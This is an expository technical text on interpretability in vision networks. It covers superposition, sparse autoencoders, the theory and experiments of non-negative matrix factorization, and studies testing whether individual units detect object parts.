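A layer with fewer units than features can't give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store the extra features by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues tested it in small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer units and then recover them.

The simplest interesting case has three features and two units. The three directions form a triangle, 120 degrees apart:

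d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the network multiplies the units' values by the matching direction's entries, adds the results and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Values of the two units | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
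| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered perfectly. Two features present together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel completely, so an image with all three has the same code as an image with none. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is present half the time.

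The trained networks followed this pattern. When features were usually present, the networks stored only the most important ones, at right angles, and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, including five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

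where wᵢ is the feature's direction and ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. In the triangle, each feature gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two available. The experiments establish that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues say that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

In the triangle, the first unit changes with all three features and the second changes with two of them. Both are polysemantic if the features are unrelated. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. Plaut and McClelland had earlier called such neurons "multiplex" and pointed out that they can still be inactive most of the time. We therefore need to measure how often a unit is active separately from how unrelated its triggers are.

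Superposition means that a layer has more features than units, so some units must take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic. Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two features stored in two units as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) make both units polysemantic, even though the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than units. Finding a polysemantic unit is therefore not enough to show superposition, because the features' directions may just not line up with the units. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), for instance, defines superposition as neurons encoding multiple concepts.

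The triangle also needs negative values, which a layer after a ReLU doesn't have. Directions with no negative entries are never more than 90 degrees apart. With two units, three such directions might be (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). When only the middle feature is present, the other two would each get a false reading of 0.71. A network can subtract a constant to remove false readings, as Elhage and colleagues observe, but this also removes weak genuine ones. In a layer with hundreds of units, non-negative directions can overlap much less if they use mostly different units.

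### Undoing superposition with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the overlapping directions by learning a dictionary with more components than the layer has units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the standard form. Let a be one row of the activation matrix, written as a column of c numbers. In the notation used so far, an encoder first computes the strengths z of the k components, and a decoder then rebuilds the activations:

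z = σ(W(a − b) + b′)

a ≈ Dz + b.

Here W is a k × c table of weights, b and b′ are lists of constants, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. Training adjusts W, D and, in many versions, the constants to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of z at zero. Without b, the second line is A ≈ ZDᵀ for a single row.

A simple encoder of this kind, with W = Dᵀ, no constants and a ReLU for σ, would produce the readings in the triangle example. It recovers the strength of a single feature exactly but halves the strengths when two are present. Doubling the weights would fix the readings for two features, but a single feature would then read at twice its true strength.

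Chiaburu and colleagues identify three structural assumptions behind the method:

- There are many more components than units (k much larger than c).
- The components are nearly at right angles. With every component scaled to length one, |dᵢ·dⱼ| stays below some small δ for each pair.
- At most K of the k components are active at once, with K much smaller than k.

The triangle satisfies the second assumption poorly because any two of its directions have a dot product of −0.5, but a space with hundreds of dimensions can hold many directions almost at right angles to each other. People usually apply NMF to deep features without making the first assumption. With 25 components for 512 units, it summarises the main patterns in a chosen set of images and can't list more features than the layer has units.

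Even if all three assumptions hold, the components may not mean anything to a person. Chiaburu and colleagues call the assumptions "at most necessary", since none of them refers to human concepts. They also cite work on concepts that a single direction can't represent, because the concepts need several dimensions or interact with each other. For example, the camera's angle relative to a horse varies continuously and may trace a curve through the space of units.

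Like the other factorizations, an SAE ignores the cells' positions, so a component can cover a small area such as a snout or a large one such as a whole lawn. Many vision SAEs don't use a separate row for each position. Chiaburu and colleagues note that the original versions of several designs learned from one list of numbers for the whole image. A component learned this way can indicate that a photograph contains a horse's head, but its activation has no position, so its spatial locality is undefined.

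## How non-negative matrix factorization works and when it recovers true parts

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is older and simpler than the sparse autoencoder. Its rule against negative entries can produce parts by itself, as people often expect, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it does. In experiments, however, it has failed to do so on some data.

### The objective and the updates

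NMF looks for the Z and D that minimize the squared error

‖A − ZDᵀ‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (ZDᵀ)ᵢⱼ)², with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

In the early work, the table A held photographs rather than network activations, with one photograph per row and one pixel per column. Each component is then also a picture, and each row of Z gives how much of each picture goes into one photograph.

The best-known algorithm comes from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It starts with positive numbers in Z and D, usually random ones, and repeats two updates:

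Z ← Z ∘ (AD) / (ZDᵀD)

D ← D ∘ (AᵀZ) / (DZᵀZ)

The circle and the fraction bar mean multiplying and dividing entry by entry. In the first line, AD measures how well each component matches the data, and ZDᵀD measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. If a component matches the data better, the ratio is above 1 and the component's strength grows. If the reconstruction is perfect, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

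In the earlier example, the cell has unit values (4, 3, 3), and the components are "leg" (2, 1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1, 3). If both strengths start at 1, the reconstruction is (2, 2, 3). Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives the cell a match of 11 with leg and 12 with grass, while the reconstruction's matches are 6 and 11. The new strengths are 11/6 = 1.83 and 12/11 = 1.09, and the squared error falls from 5 to 0.19. A second update gives 1.97 and 1.03, close to the correct values of 2 and 1.

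The entries stay non-negative because the updates only multiply and divide non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent adds a correction to each entry, which can make it negative. If the strengths start at 1 and 3, the reconstruction's match with grass is 31, compared with 12 for the data, so the grass strength has to shrink. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 changes it to 3 + 0.2 × (12 − 31) = −0.8, whereas the multiplicative update changes it to 3 × 12/31 = 1.16. The multiplicative update also leaves any entry that starts at zero stuck there.

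Lee and Seung show that their update is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. For a strength z with data match m and reconstruction match r, they choose the step size z/r. The new value is z + (z/r)(m − r) = z·m/r, so the subtraction disappears.

These steps can be large, so it isn't obvious that the error F always falls. To prove that it never rises, Lee and Seung construct a simpler function G that equals F at the current strengths z₀ and is never below F anywhere else. The update moves to the lowest point of G, z₁, which gives

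F(z₁) ≤ G(z₁) ≤ G(z₀) = F(z₀).

The same argument works for D. The argument doesn't guarantee the best possible factorization, because the error is convex (shaped like a single bowl) in Z alone and in D alone, but not in both together. The algorithm can therefore settle in a local minimum, where small changes don't reduce the error but a different factorization would.

### The 1999 face experiment

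The same two researchers had made NMF famous a year earlier with an experiment on faces. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, write that the method attracted wide attention because of the claim that its results were interpretable. For the face experiment, the two researchers aligned 2,429 frontal photographs by hand and reduced each to 19 × 19 pixels, so A had 2,429 rows and 361 columns. They factorized A with 49 components, which replaced 876,869 numbers with 136,710, and compared the result with principal component analysis (PCA) and with vector quantization by k-means clustering.

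Vector quantization assigns each photograph to a single component, so its components were typical whole faces. PCA gave "eigenfaces", some of which looked like distorted faces, though many had no obvious meaning. The NMF components were mostly confined to small areas and included several versions of mouths, noses and other features. NMF represented each face with only some of these versions.

The researchers attributed the difference to NMF's lack of subtraction. PCA components can cancel one another, so they don't need to resemble anything in the data. NMF can only add components together, so no component can remove excess brightness that another has added. A component that covers a whole face therefore fits only faces that are bright in all of those places, but one that covers a nose can be used for any face with that kind of nose. Pixels of one facial part also tend to be bright together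 across photographs, so storing them as one component is efficient.

Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity was enough by itself to learn parts. They doubted that NMF would find parts in photographs of objects that have many moving joints or are seen from very different angles. They also noted that NMF does not learn how parts fit together.

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13,232 larger photographs (101 × 101 pixels), again with 49 components, and again obtained parts of faces. In both experiments, people judged the components by looking at them.

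### Two small examples

Three four-pixel images illustrate the effect of the rule: (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The first contains only a left part, the second only a right part, and the third both.

Without centring (subtracting the average image first), PCA gives the directions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The first is the whole object and the second is the difference between its halves. PCA rebuilds the second image, (0, 0, 1, 1), exactly by subtracting half of the second direction from half of the first, but neither direction is a part of the object.

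NMF with two components gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This is the only exact answer, apart from the order of the components and their scale. (Doubling a component and halving its strengths changes nothing.)

Now suppose the images are (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The same two parts still fit exactly, but so do other components:

| Image | Strengths of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | Strengths of (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) |
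|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Both factorizations are non-negative and have zero error. The components (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3) also work, as do infinitely many pairs in between. Because the parts and the mixtures have the same objective value, neither a better algorithm nor more images like these would single out the parts. If NMF returns clean halves in this case, it is because of a lucky starting point.

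### A cone around the data

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain the difference geometrically. In the examples, the two left pixels are always equal, as are the two right pixels, so we can plot each image as a point with left brightness on the horizontal axis and right brightness on the vertical axis. A component is a ray from the origin. Every image must lie between the two rays because strengths can't be negative, and the rays must stay between the two axes because components can't be negative.

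In the first example, the points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two lie on the axes, so the rays must lie along the axes too. In the second example, the points are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), which leaves a gap between the points and each axis. Each ray can lie anywhere in its gap.

With p pixels, the plane becomes a space with p axes, and the region between the axes becomes the positive orthant, where no coordinate is negative. The k components are the edges of a cone that must contain all the data and stay inside the orthant. If every pixel of every image is brighter than some fixed positive value, the data lie away from the walls of the orthant and many cones fit. The factorization can therefore be unique only if the data contain zeros.

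The data don't have to fill the orthant, however. Donoho and Stodden prove this with the round "ice-cream cone"

{x : x₁ + … + xₚ ≥ √(p − 1) · ‖x‖}.

In three dimensions, this cone sits in the corner of a room and touches each of the three walls along one line. It leaves space near the room's edges, but the only three-edged cone that contains it and stays inside the corner is the corner itself. So data that spread widely enough to touch every wall can determine the components even if no image shows a component alone.

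### Three conditions and the Swimmer images

For images built from parts, Donoho and Stodden give three conditions that together guarantee the correct answer:

- Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative strengths, and each part in each of its positions counts as a separate component.
- Each of these components has at least one pixel that no other component uses.
- The collection contains every combination of the parts' positions.

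If the conditions hold, any exact factorization with the right number of components recovers the true ones, again apart from order and scale.

To test the theory, Donoho and Stodden drew the Swimmer images of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb can take four positions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 limb components and 4⁴ = 256 images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, with 12 for the torso and 6 for each limb. Standard NMF code recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso ("ghosts") appeared in several of them.

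The torso violates the conditions because it appears unchanged in every image. Each image contains exactly four limb components, one per limb, so if each of the 16 limb components includes a quarter of the torso, the four add up to one whole torso. Putting a whole torso in each of the left arm's four components works equally well, since every image contains exactly one of them. A seventeenth component could hold the torso separately, but factorizations that mix the torso into the limbs would fit the data just as well.

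Donoho and Stodden treat the torso as a minor deviation, which is fair for a test of their theorem. It is a more serious problem for anyone looking for object parts, because many real parts are almost always visible. Even the successful components differ from what people call parts. NMF needs 16 components for the swimmer's four limbs, one for each limb in each position, because it cannot store "arm" once and move it around the image.

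### Weaker conditions for a unique answer

Later work replaced the exclusive pixel with weaker requirements. Mathematicians call data separable when every component has such a pixel or, in documents, when every topic has a word that occurs in no other topic. Ge and Zou (2015), in *Intersecting Faces*, consider separability very strict and unlikely to hold in many engineering and biomedical datasets. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) also describes it as "relatively strong".

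The usual replacement is the sufficiently scattered condition. For Z, each row is treated as a point in a space with one axis per component, and the cone around these points must contain the ice-cream cone and be slightly larger than it. Fu and colleagues report that the factorization is unique if both Z and D meet this condition. In tests on random tables, a table nearly always met it if each column had at least k − 1 zeros, where k is the number of components. The same number of zeros may not be enough for photographs, because the zeros in those tables were in random places, while in photographs the absence of one part often goes with the absence of another.

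Ge and Zou state a necessary condition for recovering the true parts: for every two components, some row of the data must contain the first without the second, and some row the second without the first. Suppose saddles appear only on horses, and three images have the strengths (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) for horse and saddle. We could replace the component "saddle" with "saddle plus horse", change the strengths to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and still fit the images exactly. The horse component is determined because one image shows a horse alone, but the saddle component could include any amount of horse from none to a whole one.

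Fu and colleagues point out that the factorization can be unique only if both Z and D contain zeros. In an activation matrix, this means that no component can include every unit or be present in every cell.

Semi-NMF, the variant used for transformer tokens, needs its own theory. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for a semi-NMF factorization to be unique. Earlier criteria were only sufficient, so data that failed them could still have a unique factorization.

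### Could photographs or deep activations meet the conditions?

It seems to be an open question whether real images or activations satisfy any of these conditions, but we can compare them roughly.

Photographs fail the first of Donoho and Stodden's conditions whenever one object hides another. If a hand covers part of a face, the pixels there show only the hand, not the sum of the two. Photographs fail the second condition if parts can move freely, because a pixel that belongs to a mouth in one photograph can belong to a chin in another. The third condition, complete sampling, is impossible to meet in practice. Ten parts with four positions each would require 4¹⁰, or about a million, images.

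The face images used in 1999 were unusually favorable data. Hand alignment kept each feature near the same pixels, and mouths and noses vary somewhat independently from person to person. The researchers had also rescaled the brightness values so that the mean and standard deviation were both 0.25, then clipped them to the range 0 to 1. This set every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the mean to exactly zero, which put some of the data on the boundary of the non-negative orthant.

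Deep activations look better in some respects. A ReLU produces exact zeros. Each row describes a grid cell rather than a whole photograph, so one component can represent a leg anywhere in the image. Heads and legs usually occur in the same photograph but not in the same cell, so rows with only one of them are easier to find. A cell in the middle of a large lawn might contain only grass. Since rows and columns are interchangeable in the mathematics, such pure cells can play the same role as exclusive pixels.

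On the other hand, each cell's activations depend on a wide area of the image, so a cell rarely reflects only one small part. A unit that is active everywhere would behave like the swimmer's torso, and its activity could end up in any component. A network's design also doesn't ensure that the activations for "leg on grass" equal the sum of those for "leg" and "grass." The uniqueness theorems assume an exact fit, but NMF left a large error on the deep activations that Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested. We can therefore use the theorems to suggest what goes wrong, but not to prove that a component is a true part.

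### Faces that give no parts

Hoyer recounts that in 2001 Li and colleagues applied NMF to another collection of faces, ORL, and got components that covered most of the face. Hoyer repeated both experiments and got local components from the original faces and global ones from ORL. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the poorer alignment of the ORL faces. This fits the theory, since a mouth that shifts by a few pixels between photographs doesn't have its own fixed set of pixels.

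Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, notes a further difference between these experiments. The original result came from an objective called the divergence,

Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ log(Aᵢⱼ/Bᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ), with B = ZDᵀ,

while the ORL result came from squared error. This probably matters little, because the 1999 researchers had found similar components with squared error on their own faces.

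Hoyer also tried NMF on small patches of natural photographs, after splitting them into positive and negative contrast roughly as the retina does. Plain NMF produced round blobs, whereas the early visual system and most image processing use features that respond to edges in particular directions.

### Adding sparseness

Hoyer addressed this by letting the researcher set the sparseness of the components, the strengths or both, using his sparseness index. After each step, the algorithm replaces each constrained list of values with the nearest non-negative list that has the required index. On the ORL face images, components became local when their index was set to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75. On the contrast patches, setting the index of the strengths to 0.85 produced components that were edges and lines instead of blobs.

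The same control can also remove parts. On the original faces, an index of 0.8 for the components gave local features much like those of plain NMF, while an index of 0.2 gave global ones. Setting the strengths to 0.8 and leaving the components free also gave global features, because each component then appeared in few photographs and had to account for more of each one. Since all of these results came from the same photographs, whether the output looks like parts is partly the researcher's choice. Local components are therefore weak evidence about the data when the method was constrained to produce them.

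Li and colleagues proposed another variant, local NMF, for the ORL faces. It requires components to be at right angles. Two non-negative components can be at right angles only if they share no non-zero entries, so no two components can use the same pixel. The method gives localised pieces of the faces but excludes parts that overlap.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning the Hierarchical Parts of Objects by Deep Non-Smooth Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe the cost of such rules. Making either Z or D sparser tends to make the other denser, and making both sparser increases the error. Non-smooth NMF tries to avoid this by placing a fixed blurring table S between the factors:

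A ≈ ZSDᵀ, with S = (1 − θ)I + (θ/k)11ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is a k × k matrix of ones, and θ sets the amount of blur, from 0 to 1. With two components and θ = 0.5, strengths of (1, 0) become (0.75, 0.25). Z and D have to become sparser to compensate for this mixing. Yu and colleagues stacked three such factorizations and applied them to the 1999 faces. The first layer contained mostly pixels and outlines, and the second contained connected edges and contours. Whole noses, lips and eyebrows appeared only in the third. It is hard to say which layer holds the face's true parts, and the same problem arises with snouts and heads in part datasets.

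### Bars with a known answer

Spratling objected that researchers had judged NMF's components only by eye, so he tested the method on images whose true components he knew. Each 8 × 8-pixel image could contain any of 16 bars, eight horizontal and eight vertical, each present with probability 1/8. Where two bars crossed, the pixel was no darker than under one bar, which imitates one object hiding another. He compared eight versions of NMF with a neural network of his own, giving each method 32 components. He then counted how many of the 16 bars each method found, averaged over 25 trials.

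With 100 training images, most versions of NMF did poorly. The two versions that fixed the sparseness of the components did well, finding averages of 15.7 and 16 bars, and the better version of Spratling's network found 15.9. The plain versions often found fragments of bars with pixels missing and represented some bars several times.

Most versions of NMF improved considerably when the brightness of crossing bars added up, or when horizontal and vertical bars never appeared together, so their main problem was occlusion. At a crossing, two complete bars add up to a brightness of 2, but the pixel has a brightness of only 1, and NMF can't subtract the excess. Most versions failed badly with bars two pixels wide, which overlapped more.

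Sparseness constraints helped, but they added assumptions about how large parts are and how often they appear. In the hardest test, 14 bars were one pixel wide and two were nine pixels wide, and horizontal bars were four times as common as vertical ones. Only one version of NMF ever found all the bars, in one of its 25 trials, while Spratling's network found them all in 18. Requiring every component to be equally sparse assumes that all parts are about the same size, but an eye is much smaller than a head of hair.

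Spratling argues that NMF's face parts could be arbitrary too. The method selects pixels that are often bright together. Some of its face components look like facial features, while others are just compact blobs. When he trained his own network on the original faces, it learned whole faces, because large groups of the photographs share nearly the same pattern. On this view, the data contain no evidence for dividing a face at the nose, and the divisions come from the constraints.

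The bars support the first half of this argument well, since NMF did break known components into pieces, but they can't show what a face's true components are. A method that returns whole faces has not found a better set of parts, and people see noses as parts because of their shape and use, which a table of pixels doesn't record. The tests also used pixels, and occlusion affects deep activations differently because a cell that covers the border between a leg and grass can respond to both.

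### Near-zero sparseness in brain and network data

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) factorized brain scans of four people viewing thousands of photographs, and the activations of several vision networks for the same photographs. In their examples from both brains and networks, Hoyer's index was close to zero for the components and strengths of standard NMF. Each component's weights were therefore spread almost evenly over the brain locations or units, and its strengths almost evenly over the photographs, which makes it more like the swimmer's torso than one of its limbs.

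They used Bayesian NMF instead, which treats every entry of Z and D as a random quantity that is more likely to be small than large. Its components were much sparser in the same data. In simulations that mixed known sparse components, its components also matched the true ones better than those from PCA, standard NMF or a version that made only one factor sparse. In the brain region associated with object recognition, it found components that responded mainly to faces, scenes, bodies, food or text. The face component's strength had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in each photograph.

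The simulations favour a method that assumes sparseness, because the true components were sparse by design. The brain results are better support, since the ratings came from people and weren't used in the factorization. But each row of the table was a whole photograph, so the components describe types of photograph rather than places within them. The sparseness index measured how many units and photographs a component involved, not its spatial locality. Near-zero sparseness in this table therefore doesn't imply that standard NMF would give diffuse heat maps when each row is a grid cell. It does show that non-negativity doesn't reliably produce sparse factors from deep activations, and the original explanation of why NMF finds parts depended largely on non-negativity producing such factors.

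Marvi and colleagues also show that NMF depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the space of units, PCA finds the same components, rotated, but NMF finds different ones, because the non-negativity constraint applies to each unit separately. An NMF component can involve many units, but it still depends on which directions the network's units happen to represent.

### Choosing the tightest or widest cone

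If many cones fit the data, another remedy is to specify which one to prefer. Minimum-volume NMF looks for the components that enclose the data most tightly. Fu and colleagues explain that it can recover the true components even if D has no zeros, provided that Z is sufficiently scattered. This is useful for satellite images, where a material such as soil reflects some light at every wavelength and so has no zeros in its column of D.

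A unique factorization can still be wrong. In the second four-pixel example, the edges of the tightest cone are (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2). If the images really came from a left part and a right part that always occurred together, minimum-volume NMF would return these mixtures of the two parts instead of the parts themselves. It removes the ambiguity by assuming that the data reach all sides of the true cone, and in this example they don't.

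Noise causes further problems. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applied the minimum-volume method to an image of water, soil and trees. The method set water's reflectance to exactly zero at 24 wavelengths, although the true value is never zero, because shrinking a dim component reduces the volume while adding little error. In another image, weighting small volume heavily made one of the three components vanish.

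Vu Thanh and Gillis propose spreading out the strengths in Z instead of tightening D. Without noise, both approaches give the same answer under the same condition. With noise, spreading out the strengths makes Z sparser and keeps every component. But if the preference for spread is very strong, the method assigns each position to only one component, as k-means does, and makes all the groups equal in size. They therefore add a version that allows groups of different sizes.

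### The number of components and the starting point

The researcher has to choose k, and the components can change completely when k changes. In the first four-pixel example, the best single component is (1, 1, 1, 1), the whole object. With k = 2, the two halves replace it. With k = 3, NMF can keep the halves and add a useless third component, or split the left half into its two pixels, and the error is zero either way. When k goes from 1 to 2 in PCA, the first direction stays the same and a second is added. We therefore can't treat NMF with more components as a more detailed version of NMF with fewer.

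Nobody knows in advance how many components are right for a new network. Spratling found that reducing the number from 32 to the correct 16 helped some versions of NMF and slightly hurt others. Marvi and colleagues used 20 and report similar results for 10 to 30, which suggests that the exact number matters little for their data.

Finding the best factorization is also NP-hard, even when an exact one exists (Vavasis 2009, cited by Ge and Zou), so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The running time of the best general algorithm Ge and Zou cite grows steeply with k. Separable data, in which each component has a row to itself, are much easier to factorize. If the strengths in every row also add up to 1, the longest row must be a pure component. Fu and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks this row, removes its direction from all the others, and repeats the process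 k times.

For other data, researchers run the updates from several random starting points and compare the results. If two runs end with different errors, at least one has stopped at a local minimum above the lowest possible error. If they end with the same error but different components, the data may not determine a unique factorization, in which case running the algorithm for longer won't help.

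Marvi and colleagues ran Bayesian NMF 50 times, discarded components that didn't recur across runs, grouped the rest by similarity and took the median of each group. This removes components that appear only because of a run's starting point, but not errors that every run shares, such as a saddle component that also includes part of the horse.

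## Whether single units detect object parts

If each unit in a network represented a part, the columns of A would already be the heat maps, and nobody would need to factorize A, choose k or find a unique answer. This seemed plausible in 2014, when visualizations of individual units suggested that vision networks learn parts without part labels, although the researchers had looked at only a few images. Most of the systematic tests date from 2015 to 2018 and concern AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use versions of the same tests.

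### Matching units to annotated parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used the part outlines in PASCAL-Part. They dropped tiny and rare parts and merged labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel", which left 105 parts in 16 object categories. Their AlexNet had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects. They turned each unit into a part detector as follows:

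1. Crop the photograph to one object and run it through the network.
2. Treat every local peak in the unit's feature map as a detection, and find the square of the image that affects that cell.
3. Shift and resize the square with a regression trained for that unit and part, because in the last layer the square covers most of the object.
4. Count the detection as correct if the resulting box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the annotated part.

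Each detector's score was its average precision (AP). Detections are ranked by activation, and AP is the average share of correct ones as the list grows to cover more of the annotated parts. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector in the last convolutional layer | Mean AP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
| Best single unit for each part, without step 3 | 6.1 |
| Best single unit for each part | 19.0 |
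| Several of the individually best units | 18.8 |
| Several units chosen to work together | 24.2 |
| All 256 units | 9.2 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose units that work together using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters sets of units and keeps those with the highest AP. The chosen sets had about 19 units on average, and 57% of these units were not among the best individually. The best individual units tend to respond to the same view of a part, so combining them mostly adds false detections. The benefit of combining units varied greatly between parts. A single unit was enough for a person's head (58.2 AP), but combining 34 units raised the AP for a cow's head from 24.6 to 41.7.

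With these combinations, 34 of the 105 parts exceeded an AP of 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered a detector somewhat reliable. They call this number modest because they had made the test easier by removing the background, adjusting the boxes and using photographs that the network had trained on. Fewer parts would pass with single units instead of combinations. Under a looser criterion, finding more than half of a part's instances regardless of false alarms, 71 parts passed. Many units are therefore active on a part but also elsewhere.

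Some units responded to the same part in different objects, such as the wheels of both cars and bicycles. Another unit responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. All of these touch the ground, so the unit may have one meaning that nobody would think to annotate, or it may be polysemantic.

### Large parts and useful parts

Larger parts had better detectors. The correlation between a part's AP and its size relative to the object was 0.7, and a horse's torso scored 72.3 while its ear scored 6.6. But wheels and people's heads scored about 60 even though they fill only about a fifth of the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain these exceptions by arguing that a network learns discriminative parts, meaning those that help it recognise the object.

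To measure this, they blacked out one part at a time and recorded how much the score for the correct category fell. The fall had a correlation of 0.65 with the part's AP, but also a correlation of 0.87 with its size. These three figures allow an estimate of the correlation between discriminativeness and AP for parts of equal size:

(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

Size could therefore explain most of the overall relationship, because large parts are easier to detect and blacking them out hides more of the object. Wheels are good evidence that usefulness matters for some parts, but the correlation of 0.65 is weak evidence for a general rule.

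They also switched off individual units and found that, for a given category, only about nine of the 256 units in the last layer noticeably lowered the score when removed. Removing all nine lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, whereas removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. Annotators judged that 40% of the influential units responded to semantic parts, compared with 7% of all units. This may explain the optimism of 2014, since the units most important to a category are also the most likely to look like part detectors.

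The training task mattered too. With combined units, an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes reached a mean AP of 18.1, compared with 24.2 for the object detector. A deeper VGG network trained to detect objects reached 26.1.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took each unit and looked for the concept it matches best. They combined several annotated datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including 234 parts, along with objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all images and positions. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and computed its IoU with each concept's annotated regions over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and a layer's score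 is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

This IoU cutoff is low. If the unit's region and the annotated region each cover 100 cells, an overlap of 8 cells is enough (8 / 192 = 0.042). A much higher cutoff would exclude even accurate units, because the activation threshold limits the IoU to about 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of all positions. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Still, a "detector" here is a unit that matches one concept better than the others, and it may miss most instances of that concept.

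*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found few part detectors among the interpretable units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Human raters accepted the descriptions of 194 of the layer's 256 units, but only 16 of those 194 detected parts, while 114 detected objects. Objects may play the role in a scene classifier that parts play in an object classifier, since a bed helps to identify a bedroom much as a wheel helps to identify a bicycle. A layer's high overall interpretability is therefore not evidence that it represents object parts.

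A later paper on the method, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), emphasises that units can match concepts that nobody labelled during training. For example, a network trained only on scene names had units that matched trees.

### Rotating the axes

A unit that matches a concept may be no more interpretable than other directions in the activation space. Interpretable concepts might lie in most directions, in which case any set of axes would reveal some. But if training aligns concepts with individual units, other axes should be less interpretable.

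Bau and colleagues separated these hypotheses by rotating the axes. Suppose one unit detects legs and another detects grass. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new units are

0.71 × (leg + grass) and 0.71 × (grass − leg).

The sum of the two is equally active for a leg alone and for grass alone, so it no longer identifies either. But rotating back recovers both original values, so no information is lost. In the experiment, each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 units in conv5. A typical weight is therefore about 1/√256 = 1/16, so even a perfect leg unit contributes little to any one mixture.

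The rotation replaces a cell's activations a with r = Qa, where Q is a random matrix that preserves lengths and angles. Replacing the rest of the network, g, with g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the same predictions. The number of concepts with a detector nevertheless fell by 80%, and it fell gradually as the researchers applied more of the rotation. This contradicts the hypothesis that any direction is as interpretable as any other.

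Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number of interpretable units fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they also retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with a rotation and 51.9% without one, so a network can perform about as well with far fewer interpretable units.

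The 80% figure covers concepts of all kinds in a network with few part units, so the fall for parts alone could be much larger or smaller.

### An earlier result with random directions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random mixture of units, and found both sets equally meaningful. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) cites this as evidence that individual neurons don't necessarily represent the network's semantic properties.

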